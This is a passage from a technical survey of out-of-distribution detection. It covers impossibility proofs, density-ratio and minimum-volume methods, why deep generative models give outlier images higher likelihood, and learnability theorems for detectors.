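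½ · f + ½ · (1 − d) = ½ · (1 + f − d)

The proof then picks a Q for which d is at most f, which makes the error at least ½.

The algebra is correct, but the proof allows Q to equal P. In that case d = f and the error is exactly ½, so the theorem as stated would be true even if every genuine outlier were easy to detect. To fix this, suppose the detector accepts some input x and every outlier equals x. Then d = 0 and the error is at least ½, and this Q differs from P unless P also produces only x. If the detector rejects everything, f and d are both 1 for every Q, so the error is again ½.

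The baseline is ½ only when half the inputs are outliers. At the 1.3% outlier share in the dermatology data, a detector with 5% false alarms that misses every outlier has a total error of only 6.2%. The proof still works for other values of π, but the baseline changes. When d is at most f, the total error is at least f · (1 − π) + (1 − f) · π. This is a weighted average of 1 − π and π, so it is at least the smaller of the two, which is the error of the better of two trivial detectors, one that accepts everything and one that rejects everything. At π = 1.3%, accepting everything has an error of 1.3%, so the detector with an error of 6.2% does worse.

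For each fixed detector, the theorem gives a Q that defeats it. No single Q defeats every detector, because any Q other than P has a positive total variation distance from P, which some acceptance region can exploit. A later section covers the stronger worst-case results that Fang and colleagues and Garov and Chaudhuri prove for learning algorithms rather than fixed detectors.

The theorem can fail when Q is restricted. If the supports of P and Q share no point, the detector that accepts exactly the support of P makes no errors for any permitted Q. The restriction rules out the Q used in the theorem, which is concentrated on an accepted input. Seleznova and colleagues take this approach by redefining the task as finding the support of P and counting every input outside it as an outlier. They argue that the decision about x should not depend on Q, since Q has no influence on how the classifier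 labels x.

The drawback is that outliers inside the support no longer count. In the normal example the support is the whole line, so their ideal detector accepts everything, including every draw from N(3, 1). They also take P to cover the inputs the model can classify correctly, which makes the question partly about the classifier's competence.

### The outlier share

Inliers also carry no information about π, so we cannot use them to determine what share of alarms will be correct, even if we know the miss rate.

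El-Yaniv and Nisenson point out that a learner who minimises the miss rate under a cap on false alarms can ignore π, the proportion of outliers. Minimising the total error requires taking π into account. For example, with N(0, 1) inliers and N(3, 1) outliers, the cut-off that minimises total error is 1.96 at π = 20% and 2.94 at π = 1.3%. The second cut-off misses 48% of the outliers. Bomatter and colleagues note that it is impossible to choose a threshold by trading off the two error rates without outlier data.

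Unlabelled inputs from deployment narrow down π and the miss rate but do not in general determine them. Balachandran (2026) proves this in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* by comparing two cases that produce the same unlabelled stream. In the first, there are no outliers, but the inliers drift until 14.5% of them fall in the region that used to hold the most unusual 10%. In the second, the inliers do not drift, but 5% of inputs are outliers that look exactly like the inliers in that region, so it again receives 14.5% of the stream. A rule that keeps false alarms at 10% in the first case can reject only 10% of the stream, so in the second it catches at most 10/14.5, or 69%, of the outliers.

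### Outliers that nobody chose to be difficult

These arguments let an adversary choose the outlier distribution Q, but nobody selects photos of carpets to defeat a skin classifier, so a worst-case miss rate of 100% does not predict the miss rate in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do reasonably well in practice because real data have "certain good properties" and the cases are "average-case".

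The two-world argument holds even without an adversary, as long as two kinds of outlier could both occur. Li and colleagues tested outlier scores based on classifier confidence, using 14 networks trained on ImageNet. At thresholds that accepted 95% of inliers, the detectors missed more than 60% of outliers on average. They did about as well as chance on photographs of striped textures, which were not taken to fool a detector.

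In other applications, an adversary produces the outliers. El-Yaniv and Nisenson describe an intruder who watches legitimate users of an authentication system and copies their most common behaviour. The intruder's actions may be even more typical than the users' own, like the draws from N(0, 0.1²), and a detector that rejects rare behaviour will let them through.

The claim that the outliers are not adversarial is an assumption about Q, and it must be specific enough to rule out some choices of Q. El-Yaniv and Nisenson show that such an assumption can easily fail to constrain the adversary. They consider requiring a minimum Kullback–Leibler divergence between P and Q, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between their densities. If the average is over P, the adversary can meet the requirement by almost never producing one input that is common under P and otherwise keeping the same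 strategy. If the average is over Q, the requirement does constrain the adversary, because Q must put probability on inputs that are rare under P.

Evidence for the assumption must come from outside the inlier data. Zhang and colleagues consider it reasonable that CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of animals and vehicles, and a set of house-number photographs have disjoint supports, since nobody would expect to find a house number in CIFAR-10 however many images they drew. They also call the assumption "untestable". It rests on knowledge of how people collected the two sets of photographs. Likewise, a developer who reports a 15% miss rate for the detector in the normal example has assumed that outliers come from N(3, 1) or something close to it, and the figure means little unless the report states that assumption.

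## Density thresholds and the outlier distribution they assume

A detector's score also implies an assumption about outliers, even if its builder never stated one. For the oldest score, the inlier density p(x), we can derive this assumption from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, proved in 1933. Suppose the outlier density q(x) is also known. By the lemma, a detector that rejects inputs whose likelihood ratio q(x)/p(x) exceeds some cut-off c has the lowest miss rate of any detector with the same or a lower false-alarm rate.

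The proof is short. Let A* contain the inputs that this rule accepts, those with q(x) ≤ c · p(x). Let A be the acceptance region of a rival whose false-alarm rate is no higher, so that P(A) ≥ P(A*). Inputs that only the rival accepts have q(x) > c · p(x), and inputs that only the ratio rule accepts have q(x) ≤ c · p(x). Adding up both groups gives

Q(A) − Q(A*) ≥ c · (P(A) − P(A*)) ≥ 0

so the rival misses at least as many outliers.

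With N(0, 1) inliers and N(3, 1) outliers, the ratio q(x)/p(x) is exp(3x − 4.5). It rises with x, which is why the one-sided detector did better than the two-sided one on those outliers. The lemma also explains how a badly fitted model could beat the exact one. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model with density proportional to p(x)/q(x) ranks inputs optimally for outliers drawn from q, however poorly it describes the inliers.

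### Low density as a likelihood ratio

Most density-based detectors don't specify an outlier density q. They reject x when the inlier density p(x) is low, which is equivalent to rejecting x when the likelihood ratio q(x)/p(x) is high for a q that equals 1 everywhere. A density threshold is therefore the best detector for outliers spread evenly over the input space with respect to µ, the reference measure that defines the density. No probability distribution is uniform over the whole real line, but a uniform distribution on an interval that contains nearly all the inliers gives nearly the same rule.

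Suppose the outliers are uniform between −10 and 10 and the inliers are again N(0, 1). Rejecting everything beyond ±1.96, where the density is lowest, misses 19.6% of these outliers, while rejecting everything above 1.645 misses 58%. For outliers from N(3, 1), the second rule was better, missing 9% against 15% for the first. In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2020) trace the interpretation of density scores as ratios with a default uniform denominator to a 1994 paper by Christopher Bishop.

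### Minimum-volume sets

A density cut-off is hard to choose directly because few people know what density an outlier should have. *Learning Minimum Volume Sets* (Scott and Nowak, 2006) starts instead from the share of inliers to accept. Among all regions that hold at least 95% of the inliers, the minimum-volume set is the one with the smallest µ, where µ is a reference measure such as ordinary volume. With ordinary volume and normally distributed inliers, this set is an ellipsoid. If µ is a probability distribution, µ(A) is the probability that region A accepts an outlier drawn from µ. The minimum-volume set then has the lowest miss rate for such outliers among regions that reject at most 5% of inliers.

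Every set of the form "density above some level" is a minimum-volume set. If the developer fixes the share of inliers to accept, rather than the density level, rescaling µ does not change the set. For N(0, 1) inliers and µ uniform on ±10, accepting inputs whose density relative to µ is above 0.25 gives a cut-off of ±2.63. Widening µ to ±100 and keeping the same level moves the cut-off to ±3.40. The minimum-volume set containing 95% of the inliers ends at ±1.96 under both references.

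To find the set from n inliers, Scott and Nowak fix a family of candidate regions and pick the one with the smallest volume among those that contain at least 95% − φ of the sample. The tolerance φ is large enough that, with high probability, the sample share of every region in the family lies within φ of its true share. When that holds, the best region in the family passes the test, so the chosen region is no larger than the best one. Its true share is at least 95% − 2φ. For a family of VC dimension V and confidence 1 − δ, they use

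φ = √( 32 · (V · ln n + ln(8/δ)) / n )

Intervals on a line have V = 2. With a million inliers and 95% confidence, the formula guarantees only that the chosen interval holds at least 88.5% of the inliers, and with 10,000 it guarantees 40%. A separate calibration set controls the false-alarm rate far more tightly, but it lacks the formula's guarantee about volume. If the families grow suitably with n, both the volume and the share of inliers converge to their ideal values for every P. How fast they converge depends on how smooth the boundary of the minimum-volume set is. Earlier results on the speed of convergence assumed a smooth density instead.

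In *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, Platt, Schölkopf and colleagues proposed a more practical method, the one-class support vector machine. The user sets a bound ν on the probability that an inlier falls outside the region. The method uses a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are, to map the inliers into a feature space, then finds the plane that separates most of them from the origin by the widest margin. An input's score is a weighted sum of its similarities to some of the training points. With a Gaussian kernel and equal weights on all points, that sum is an ordinary density estimate.

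The one-class SVM uses the origin as a stand-in for the outliers, and this choice is not neutral. Scott and Nowak cite a proof by Vert and Vert that the method converges to a density level set. That density is defined relative to ordinary volume in the developer's input coordinates, so the implied outliers are uniform in those coordinates.

### Artificial outliers

If density thresholds assume that outliers come from µ, a developer can draw some and train an ordinary classifier to tell them from the inliers. Engineers had used this trick for years as a heuristic. Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, showed when it is exact. Let h(x) be the density of the inliers relative to µ, and let ρ be the level below which an input counts as an outlier. Give inliers a total weight of s = 1/(1 + ρ) and artificial outliers a weight of 1 − s. Then

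probability that x is an inlier = s · h(x) / (s · h(x) + 1 − s)

which exceeds one half exactly when h(x) > ρ. The best classifier for this mixture therefore accepts exactly the inputs whose density is above ρ. Davenport, Baraniuk and Scott (2006), in *Learning Minimum Volume Sets with Support Vector Machines*, use artificial outliers in the same way for minimum-volume sets, where the false-alarm rate is fixed instead of ρ.

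The classifier's error is

1/(1 + ρ) · (1 − P(A)) + ρ/(1 + ρ) · µ(A)

This is the total error from the first section, with µ in place of Q and an outlier share of π = ρ/(1 + ρ). Choosing a density level therefore also means assuming an outlier share. A level of 0.25 corresponds to π = 20%, and a level of about 0.013 corresponds to π = 1.3%. Steinwart and colleagues likewise write that "anomalies are actually modeled by both µ and ρ".

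The developer can estimate both terms of this error, the first from held-out inliers and the second by drawing as many samples from µ as desired. Earlier work judged such methods by the volume of the region where the estimated level set and the true one disagree. Steinwart and colleagues "strongly believe" that no method can estimate this volume with guaranteed accuracy from a test set of inliers, but they prove that the disagreement shrinks to zero exactly when the classification error approaches its minimum. The classification error therefore gives the field a way to compare two algorithms on a test set, which it had lacked.

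The estimated miss rate applies only to the artificial outliers, and the developer can raise or lower it by choosing a different µ. The same ±1.96 detector misses 19.6% of outliers that are uniform on ±10, 2% of those that are uniform on ±100, and every outlier from N(0, 0.1²).

The gap is wider for images, because practically every image drawn uniformly from the space of pixel values looks like television static. A classifier could separate static from photographs almost perfectly by checking whether neighbouring pixels resemble each other, but it would also accept every photograph of a carpet as an inlier. The method also works when the developer has no formula for µ but can sample from it, for instance by drawing from a collection of real auxiliary outliers.

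### The same data in other coordinates

Uniform outliers are uniform only in a particular set of coordinates. Let x have density 2x between 0 and 1, so larger values are more typical. Now record the same quantity as v = x⁴, as an engineer might who measures the heat an object radiates instead of its absolute temperature. To find the density of v, divide the density of x by the rate at which v changes with x:

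2x / (4x³) = 1/(2x²) = 1/(2√v)

The density of v falls as v rises, so larger values are now less typical, which is the exact opposite of the ranking by the density of x. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, a density threshold on x rejects every x below 0.224, while one on v rejects every x above 0.975, so the two thresholds reject no input in common.

Both detectors are correct, and each is the best one for a different outlier distribution. Outliers that are uniform in v have density 4x³ in x, so most of them have large x.

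| Detector | Miss rate, outliers uniform in x | Miss rate, outliers uniform in v |
|---|---|---|
| Low density of x (rejects x < 0.224) | 78% | 99.8% |
| Low density of v (rejects x > 0.975) | 97% | 90% |

A third engineer could record u = x², whose density is 1 everywhere between 0 and 1, so a density threshold could not distinguish between inputs in that range.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that for any inlier density p that is positive on a convex region, and any continuous score s bounded below by a positive number, there is an invertible change of coordinates that makes the density at every input x equal s(x). The construction replaces only the last coordinate, with the integral of p/s from 0 up to its value. This stretches the space by a factor of p/s at each point, so the new density is p divided by p/s, which is s. A perfect model of the inliers can therefore produce any ranking of the inputs,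 depending on the coordinates used to represent them.

Default coordinates can mislead too. In an example by Le Lan and Dinh, nearly all of 15,625 pixels are shades of black, about one in a thousand is white, and about one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. A person would notice the white pixels, but they have the same density as the black ones, because they all lie in a tiny cube of colour space while the black ones are spread over a cube a thousand times larger. A density threshold would flag only the grey pixels, which are nearly invisible among the black. Le Lan and Dinh note that for discrete data such as text, how the input is divided into categories has a similar effect.

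The likelihood ratio does not have this problem, because a change of coordinates divides p and q by the same factor, which cancels. Le Lan and Dinh therefore recommend density ratios and describe the denominator as "an explicit guess on how the anomalies should be distributed".

### Outlier images with higher likelihood

Until 2018, estimating p for data as complex as images seemed to be the main obstacle. Deep generative models then became good enough to compute densities for photographs, and Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested whether low density would identify out-of-distribution images. They trained Glow, a model that converts images into random noise through invertible steps, on CIFAR-10's images of animals and vehicles, and measured how many bits per dimension it needed to encode new images. Fewer bits mean a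 higher density.

A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 used an average of 3.464 bits per dimension to encode CIFAR-10 test images and 2.389 to encode photographs of house numbers from SVHN. An image has 3,072 dimensions, so the gap is about 3,300 bits, which means a typical house number had a density around 10⁹⁹⁰ times that of a typical CIFAR-10 image. With a model trained on pictures of clothing, clothing needed 2.958 bits per dimension and handwritten digits 1.833. Two other kinds of generative model gave the same result, and averaging five copies of Glow barely changed it. Images of a single constant colour had the highest density, at 0.589 bits per dimension. However, a model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher density.

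Nalisnick and colleagues traced the pattern to variance. Images of house numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 images but vary less around them. The researchers approximated the log-density of a simplified version of Glow near the average image and found that it must be higher for any data with the same mean and a smaller variance, whatever the model's parameters. To check this, they reduced the variance of images by turning them partly grey, and the likelihood rose. The house numbers resemble the stuck sensor's readings in the earlier example, which came from N(0, 0.1²) and fell in the middle of the inliers.

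A density threshold assumes that outliers are uniformly distributed over pixel values, and a density model can still detect outliers that resemble this distribution. Bomatter and colleagues trained a more recent model on CIFAR-10 and applied 19 kinds of corruption to the dataset's test images. The likelihood score detected four kinds of random pixel noise perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00. Its AUROC was 0.19 on images with reduced contrast and 0.20 on images with Gaussian blur, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Unlike the noisy images, the blurred ones do not resemble draws from the uniform distribution.

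### Typical sets or estimation error

Researchers disagreed about the cause. One explanation is that house numbers really do have a high density under the inlier distribution. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) uses a standard normal distribution in d dimensions to show how this could happen. The density is highest at the mean, but there is so little volume near the mean that samples lie at a distance of about √d from it. For d = 3,072 that distance is about 55, and samples almost never fall close to the mean. The region that holds nearly all the samples is called the typical set. The paper proposes rejecting an input when its log-density is far from the average in either direction. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) reports that a generalised version of this test worked well in the usual experiments,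 and concludes that the earlier failures do not clearly prove that the model is faulty.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the models estimate density incorrectly, since house numbers have zero density under the true CIFAR-10 distribution. They use an example to show how small the error could be. Suppose the inliers are spread evenly over a million possible inputs, each with probability 10⁻⁶, and there are 10,000 possible outliers. If a model wrongly moves 1% of its probability to the outliers and spreads it evenly, each outlier gets probability 10⁻⁶, slightly more than the 0.99 × 10⁻⁶ left for each inlier. The average log-likelihood on held-out inliers drops by only about 0.01. With 100 possible outliers, moving 0.01% of the probability is enough, and the drop is about 0.0001. A model can therefore generate convincing images and score almost perfectly on held-out inliers, yet still rank every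 outlier above every inlier.

They also argue that the typical set is an arbitrary choice. In long sequences of independent zeros and ones where each entry is 1 with probability 75%, the all-ones sequence is the most probable single sequence, but it isn't in the typical set, which consists of sequences with about 75% ones. Replacing one of those with the all-ones sequence gives a set of the same size with a higher total probability, but using it as the acceptance region would make an ordinary sequence an outlier. High probability and small size therefore cannot single out the typical set as the right acceptance region.

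This argument rules out the typical set as a definition of "inlier", but it does not establish why Glow failed. The million-input example proves that a tiny error would be enough to cause the failure, but it does not prove that Glow made one. Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence by training another model to assign lower density to particular outlier images. Its likelihoods on inliers remained high, so models of this type can represent a distribution without the error.

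Le Lan and Dinh disagree with Zhang and colleagues about whether the inlier distribution p and the outlier distribution q have disjoint supports. If they do, a good enough model of p would detect every outlier, and the choice of q would not matter. Zhang and colleagues argue that no change of coordinates can raise the density of an input from zero to above that of an input with positive density. Le Lan and Dinh reply that adding even slight Gaussian noise to the photographs makes every density positive, and they doubt that natural image collections are completely disjoint.

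The typicality test also assumes an outlier distribution, since thresholding any score is the best test against a q whose ratio to p rises with that score. For the typicality test, that ratio is highest where the density is unusually high or unusually low. Which points a density threshold rejects also depends on the coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh point out that if a normal distribution is described by distance and direction from its mean, the density near the mean becomes low, so a plain density threshold would reject the centre even without a typicality test.

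### A goodness-of-fit test with an explicit outlier model

*The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter et al., 2026) detects outliers by testing noise vectors instead of using the density. A continuous normalising flow maps each image x invertibly to a noise vector z. If the model is perfect, the 3,072 entries of an inlier's z are independent draws from N(0, 1), so a single image provides thousands of draws to test. The Anderson–Darling statistic measures how far the sorted entries depart from a normal distribution. A second statistic divides the standard deviation of z's frequency spectrum by its mean, which gives 1 for pure noise and more when entries depend on their neighbours. The detector converts each statistic into its rank among calibration inliers and uses the higher rank as the score.

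For the miss rate, Bomatter and colleagues say outright that they need an assumption about how outliers relate to inliers, and they give one. Writing b for a positive number and D for the number of dimensions, they assume the outlier density

q(x) = b⁻ᴰ · exp( (b² − 1)/(2b²) · ‖z‖² ) · p(x)

where ‖z‖ is the length of the noise vector that belongs to x. (The published formula omits the 2 in the denominator and uses the length of x, but their proof requires this version.) At b = 1 the outliers are identical to the inliers. For b above 1 they lie further out in the tails, and their noise vectors follow N(0, b²) in every entry instead of N(0, 1). Bomatter and colleagues chose the formula because it gives this convenient result, and because it fits a common intuition that outliers live in the tails.

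The second statistic does not react to scale, so outliers of this kind pass it as often as inliers do. For a detector that rejects when the higher rank exceeds t and has a false-alarm rate of a, the miss rate becomes

(1 − a)/t · (share of outliers whose normality rank is at most t)

The derivation assumes that the two statistics are independent, and their calibration curves suggest this is nearly true. At a 5% false alarm rate, t is then √0.95, or about 0.975, and the miss rate is 0.975 times that of the normality test alone.

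The formula for q also determines the best possible detector. When b is above 1, the likelihood ratio depends only on ‖z‖ and increases with it, so by the Neyman–Pearson lemma the best test rejects the longest noise vectors. In 3,072 dimensions at a 5% false-alarm rate, this test misses fewer than 2% of outliers with b = 1.05 and about half of those with b = 1.02. Under this assumption, the frequency statistic doesn't help detect outliers and uses up part of the false-alarm allowance.

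In the experiments, however, the frequency statistic was the better of the two at detecting motion blur and pixellation, and the house numbers it flagged had noise vectors with checkerboard patterns. Those vectors are not scaled-up noise, so the assumed q does not describe them, and the formula does not give the rate at which the detector misses such images. The AUROC results, which compare the new detector with three older scores, therefore depend only on the test images. The compression score subtracts the image's size as a PNG file, which amounts to using the compressor as q.

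| Inliers | Outliers | Likelihood | Typicality | Compression | Goodness of fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.782 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | Celebrity faces | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.615 | 0.671 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.729 | 0.986 |
| House numbers | Celebrity faces | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.884 | 0.996 |
| Celebrity faces | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.224 | 0.910 |
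| Celebrity faces | House numbers | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.077 | 0.986 |

The goodness-of-fit test has the highest AUROC in five of the six rows and is a close second in the sixth. Its weakest result, 0.671, is for celebrity faces against CIFAR-10. Over the 19 corruptions it averages 0.85, against 0.59 for the likelihood, and its lowest value is 0.60, for reduced contrast. The compression score improves on the likelihood when the model is trained on CIFAR-10 but does much worse than the likelihood when the model is trained on faces, so a ratio with the wrong q can perform worse than the default.

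Le Lan and Dinh also proved that in two or more dimensions, for any two points, an invertible map exists that swaps them and leaves a normal distribution unchanged. Applying such a map to the output of a perfect flow gives another perfect flow, in which a chosen outlier lands where a typical inlier used to be. Both flows fit the inliers equally well, so where house numbers land in the noise, and therefore whether the new test detects them, depends on the network's architecture and training. Bomatter and colleagues saw a side effect of this in CIFAR-10 itself, where their network failed to turn large patches of constant background into proper noise and the normality statistic flagged ordinary inliers.

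## Proofs that detection cannot be learned in general

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, defined what it would mean for a learning algorithm to succeed at out-of-distribution detection and proved that in general none does. The earlier arguments in this report left open whether an algorithm could succeed without the assumptions about outliers that the detectors in the previous section make. Those arguments take a finished detector and find outliers that defeat it, but an algorithm can return a different detector for each inlier distribution. Fang and colleagues extended the 2022 results to AUROC in 2024, and Garov and Chaudhuri strengthened them in 2025.

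### A definition of learnability

A learner is an algorithm that takes n inliers and returns an acceptance region from a fixed family, such as all intervals on a line. Fang and colleagues call detection learnable on a domain space if some learner satisfies, for every pair (P, Q) and outlier share π in that space,

average total error of the returned region − lowest total error in the family ≤ ε(n)

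The average is over random samples of n inliers, and ε(n) shrinks to zero as n grows. The learner is compared with the best region in its family, which may itself make errors, so overlap between P and Q alone does not violate the definition. This is uniform learnability because the bound ε(n) is the same for every pair. A developer who wants to come within 1% of the best region can therefore calculate how many inliers are needed without knowing P or Q.

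In the full version of the problem, the learner also sorts the inputs it accepts into classes. Unless stated otherwise, the discussion below covers the single-class case, where the learner only accepts or rejects inputs.

The domain spaces that Fang and colleagues study contain each pair with every possible π. They prove that on such a space, any learner that meets the definition also meets the stricter requirement from the first section, which is to come close to the lowest weighted error for every weight. Garov and Chaudhuri require less of the learner, so an impossibility proof in their setting is a stronger result. They fix π and give the learner its value. They also consider non-uniform learnability, where the learner chooses how many inliers to draw and must then come within ε of the best region with probability at least 1 − δ.

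### The linear condition

The learner is trained only on inliers, so the region it returns does not depend on π. For a fixed pair (P, Q) and a given n, its average false-alarm rate f and average miss rate m are therefore constant as π varies, and its average total error, (1 − π) · f + π · m, is a straight line when plotted against π.

Each region in the family has a straight line of its own, and the lowest total error at each π is the lower edge of all these lines. That edge can bend where one region takes over from another as the best. If the learner's lines approach the edge as n grows, the edge must be straight too, because a limit of straight lines is straight. At π = 0 the edge equals the lowest false-alarm rate in the family, and at π = 1 it equals the lowest miss rate. Learnability therefore requires, for every π,

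lowest total error = (1 − π) · lowest false-alarm rate + π · lowest miss rate

Fang and colleagues call this the linear condition. They show that it holds exactly when the family contains regions that come arbitrarily close to both minima at once. They arrived at the condition by plotting the error of a common detector, trained on 15,000 to 25,000 inliers, against π. The detector's error formed straight lines. The lowest possible error was also straight, except when inliers and outliers overlapped, which made it bend.

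If the domain space contains only one pair, with π unknown, the linear condition is also sufficient. The learner can be designed for that pair, so it can return a region whose inlier and outlier errors are both nearly minimal without looking at the data.

### Overlap with an unknown outlier share

Suppose a detector can tell only whether a photograph is sharp or blurred. Half of the inliers are blurred, and so is every outlier. Accepting everything gives a total error of π. Accepting only sharp photographs catches all the outliers but rejects half of the inliers, so its total error is (1 − π)/2. The other two regions, accepting only blurred photographs and accepting nothing, are never better than these. The lowest total error is therefore

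min{π, (1 − π)/2}

The lowest total error in the family rises to 1/3 at π = 1/3 and then falls again. The linear condition would require it to be 0 at every π, because the family's lowest false-alarm rate and lowest miss rate are both 0.

Collecting more inliers does not help. Suppose the learner accepts blurred photographs with probability c. Its error exceeds the lowest possible error by (1 − c)/2 when π is close to 0, and by c when π is close to 1. The larger of these two excesses is smallest at c = 1/3, where both equal 1/3.

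The learner can find out from its sample that half of the inliers are blurred, but not whether π is above or below 1/3. A learner that knows π is between 1.3% and 10.3%, as in the two dermatology test sets, minimises the total error by accepting everything. Garov and Chaudhuri note that detection can be learnable despite overlap when the learner knows π.

Fang and colleagues prove more generally that detection is not learnable if a domain space contains an overlapping pair with every possible π, and the family's lowest false-alarm rate and lowest miss rate on that pair are both zero. The second condition holds for any family that can both accept everything, which raises no false alarms, and reject everything, which misses no outliers. Two distributions overlap if both densities are positive on a set of positive probability, or equivalently if their total variation distance is below 1. The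 outliers on the diagonal line in the earlier example therefore do not overlap with the inliers.

If all pairs of P and Q are allowed, detection is unlearnable whenever the family contains two different regions. One region accepts some input x that the other rejects, and the proof puts all inliers and all outliers on x. The lowest total error is then the smaller of π and 1 − π, although the lowest inlier error and the lowest outlier error are both zero when taken separately. Like the theorem in the GradPCA paper, this proof lets Q equal P, which leaves no difference to detect. The example of the blurred photographs reaches the same conclusion without setting Q equal to P, at least for a family that contains the two regions used there.

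The result is less definite with several inlier classes. Fang and colleagues conjecture that detection is then sometimes learnable despite overlap, because the lowest inlier error may no longer be zero. A simple example supports this, in which the overlap consists of blurred photographs that are equally likely to show either of two diseases. If a wrong diagnosis has a loss of 1 and rejecting an inlier has a loss of 0.3, guessing the disease of an inlier has an expected loss of 0.5. Rejecting these photographs is therefore the best choice whether they are inliers or outliers, so the choice doesn't depend on π.

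### Disjoint supports and a limited family

Fang and colleagues prove that, at least for hypothesis families of finite VC dimension, detection is not learnable in general even when the supports of P and Q share no point, so overlap is not the only obstacle.

Intervals on a line, which have a VC dimension of 2, illustrate why. Put half of the inliers at 1, half at 3, and all the outliers at 2. The supports are disjoint, but no interval accepts 1 and 3 and rejects 2. The interval from 1 to 3 accepts every outlier, for a total error of π. An interval around 1 alone rejects half of the inliers, for a total error of (1 − π)/2. The lowest error is min{π, (1 − π)/2}, as with the blurred photographs.

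The theorem covers all disjoint pairs. Besides the family's finite VC dimension, it assumes that each input is rejected by at least one region and that there is no limit on how many inputs a region can accept. The proof starts with a region that accepts at least two more inputs than the VC dimension. These inputs can therefore be divided into two groups such that no region accepts all of the first and rejects all of the second. The proof spreads the inliers evenly over the first group and the outliers evenly over the second.

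The region that accepts all the inputs raises no false alarms. If another region rejects all the outliers, the lowest false alarm rate and the lowest miss rate are both zero. But the lowest total error is positive because no region both accepts all the inliers and rejects all the outliers, so the linear condition fails. If no region rejects all the outliers, the proof treats each outlier as a separate distribution. Some region rejects that outlier, so its lowest miss rate is zero. An extended linear condition, which covers mixtures of several outlier distributions, then requires a single region that rejects them all, and none exists.

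If the set of possible inputs is infinite, the theorem applies to the neural networks people train as detectors, because a network of fixed size with standard activation functions has a finite VC dimension. But the proof relies on the limits of a particular family of detectors. For example, two intervals can separate 1 and 3 from 2 where one interval cannot, and a more flexible network might likewise make whatever division the fixed one cannot.

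### The results for AUROC

AUROC does not depend on the outlier share π, so not knowing π cannot prevent a learner from reaching a high AUROC. Here the learner returns a score, and detection is learnable if the average gap between the score's AUROC and the best AUROC in the family of scores shrinks to zero at the same rate for every pair of inlier and outlier distributions. Fang and colleagues show that detection is not learnable in general under this definition either, because the learner does not know which outliers it will face.

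In the photograph example, half the inliers are again sharp and half are blurred. If all outliers are blurred, the best score rates blurred photographs as more unusual. An outlier then outscores the sharp half of the inliers and ties with the blurred half, for an AUROC of 0.75. If all outliers are sharp, the opposite score also reaches 0.75. An equal mixture of the two kinds of outlier has the same distribution as the inliers, so every score has an AUROC of 0.5 on it. A score's AUROC on the mixture is the average of its AUROCs on blurred and sharp outliers, so at least one of those is 0.5 or lower, which is at least 0.25 below the best possible.

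The linear condition for AUROC, which generalises this example, requires the best AUROC on a mixture of two outlier distributions to equal the weighted average of the best AUROCs on each. On the space of all pairs, this condition fails whenever the family of scores contains two that rank the same two inputs in opposite orders.

For disjoint supports, Fang and colleagues again have to limit the family of scores. Let d be the VC dimension of the comparisons "x scores higher than x′" made by scores in the family, and suppose that for every input, some score in the family ranks it as more unusual than every other input. If the number of possible inputs is at least (28d + 14) · log(14d + 7), detection is not learnable. With d = 10 and natural logarithms, about 1,470 possible inputs are enough to make detection unlearnable.

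### Disjoint supports with no limit on the family

If the family contains every possible region, the linear condition always holds for disjoint supports, because the region that accepts exactly the support of P makes no errors at any π. The condition is necessary but not sufficient for learning, so a learner may still be unable to find this region. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that for every learner, some pair of distributions with disjoint supports gives an average total error of at least π(1 − π), even if the learner knows π, can return any region and can draw any number of inliers.

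Suppose some learner has an average total error of at most λ on every disjoint pair. Suppose first that the inliers are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1 and every outlier is at 2. The learner must eventually stop, so for any probability below 1, there is a number M such that it stops within M draws with at least that probability.

The next distribution removes a gap of width ε from the interval and moves its probability to the point 3. We can sample from it by drawing uniformly from the original interval and replacing every draw that lands in the gap with a 3. All M draws miss the gap with probability at least 1 − Mε, which is 99.9% for M = 1,000 and ε = one millionth. When they miss it, the learner receives the same sample as it would from the uniform distribution and returns the same region.

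If every outlier lies at a single point y inside the gap, the supports are disjoint, so by assumption the learner's total error is at most λ. A learner that accepts y misses every outlier, so its total error is at least π times the probability that it accepts y. That probability is therefore at most λ/π. With uniform inliers it can be larger by at most Mε plus the small chance that the learner needs more than M draws, and both terms can be made as small as desired.

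This holds for every y between 0 and 1. With uniform inliers, the learner therefore accepts on average at most a share λ/π of the interval, and its false-alarm rate is at least 1 − λ/π. The total error on the first pair is then at least (1 − π)(1 − λ/π), and this too can be at most λ:

λ ≥ (1 − π)(1 − λ/π), which rearranges to λ ≥ π(1 − π)

A larger sample does not help because the width of the gap is chosen after the sample size M. If a learner draws a million inliers, the gap can be a billionth wide. Non-uniform learnability fails as well. A learner that came within ε of the best region with probability 1 − δ would have an average error of at most ε + δ, and setting both to a third of π(1 − π) contradicts the bound. At π = 0.1, no learner can guarantee an error of at most 3% with 97% confidence on every disjoint pair.

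At π = 0.1 the bound is 0.09, while a detector that accepts everything has an error of 0.10. This seems to leave room for a learner that is slightly better than the trivial detector in the worst case, but a small change to the proof removes it. When the outlier sits in the gap, the proof counts only the misses, although the learner also raises false alarms on that pair, at nearly the same rate as on the full interval. Let c be the average share of the interval that the learner accepts. It must accept some point y with probability at least c. With the outliers at y, its total error is at least

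(1 − π)(1 − c) + πc

minus an amount as small as desired. This is a weighted average of 1 − π and π, so it is at least the smaller of the two. On disjoint pairs, then, no learner has a better worst case than the better of two detectors that ignore the data, one accepting everything and one rejecting everything.

### A no-free-lunch bound

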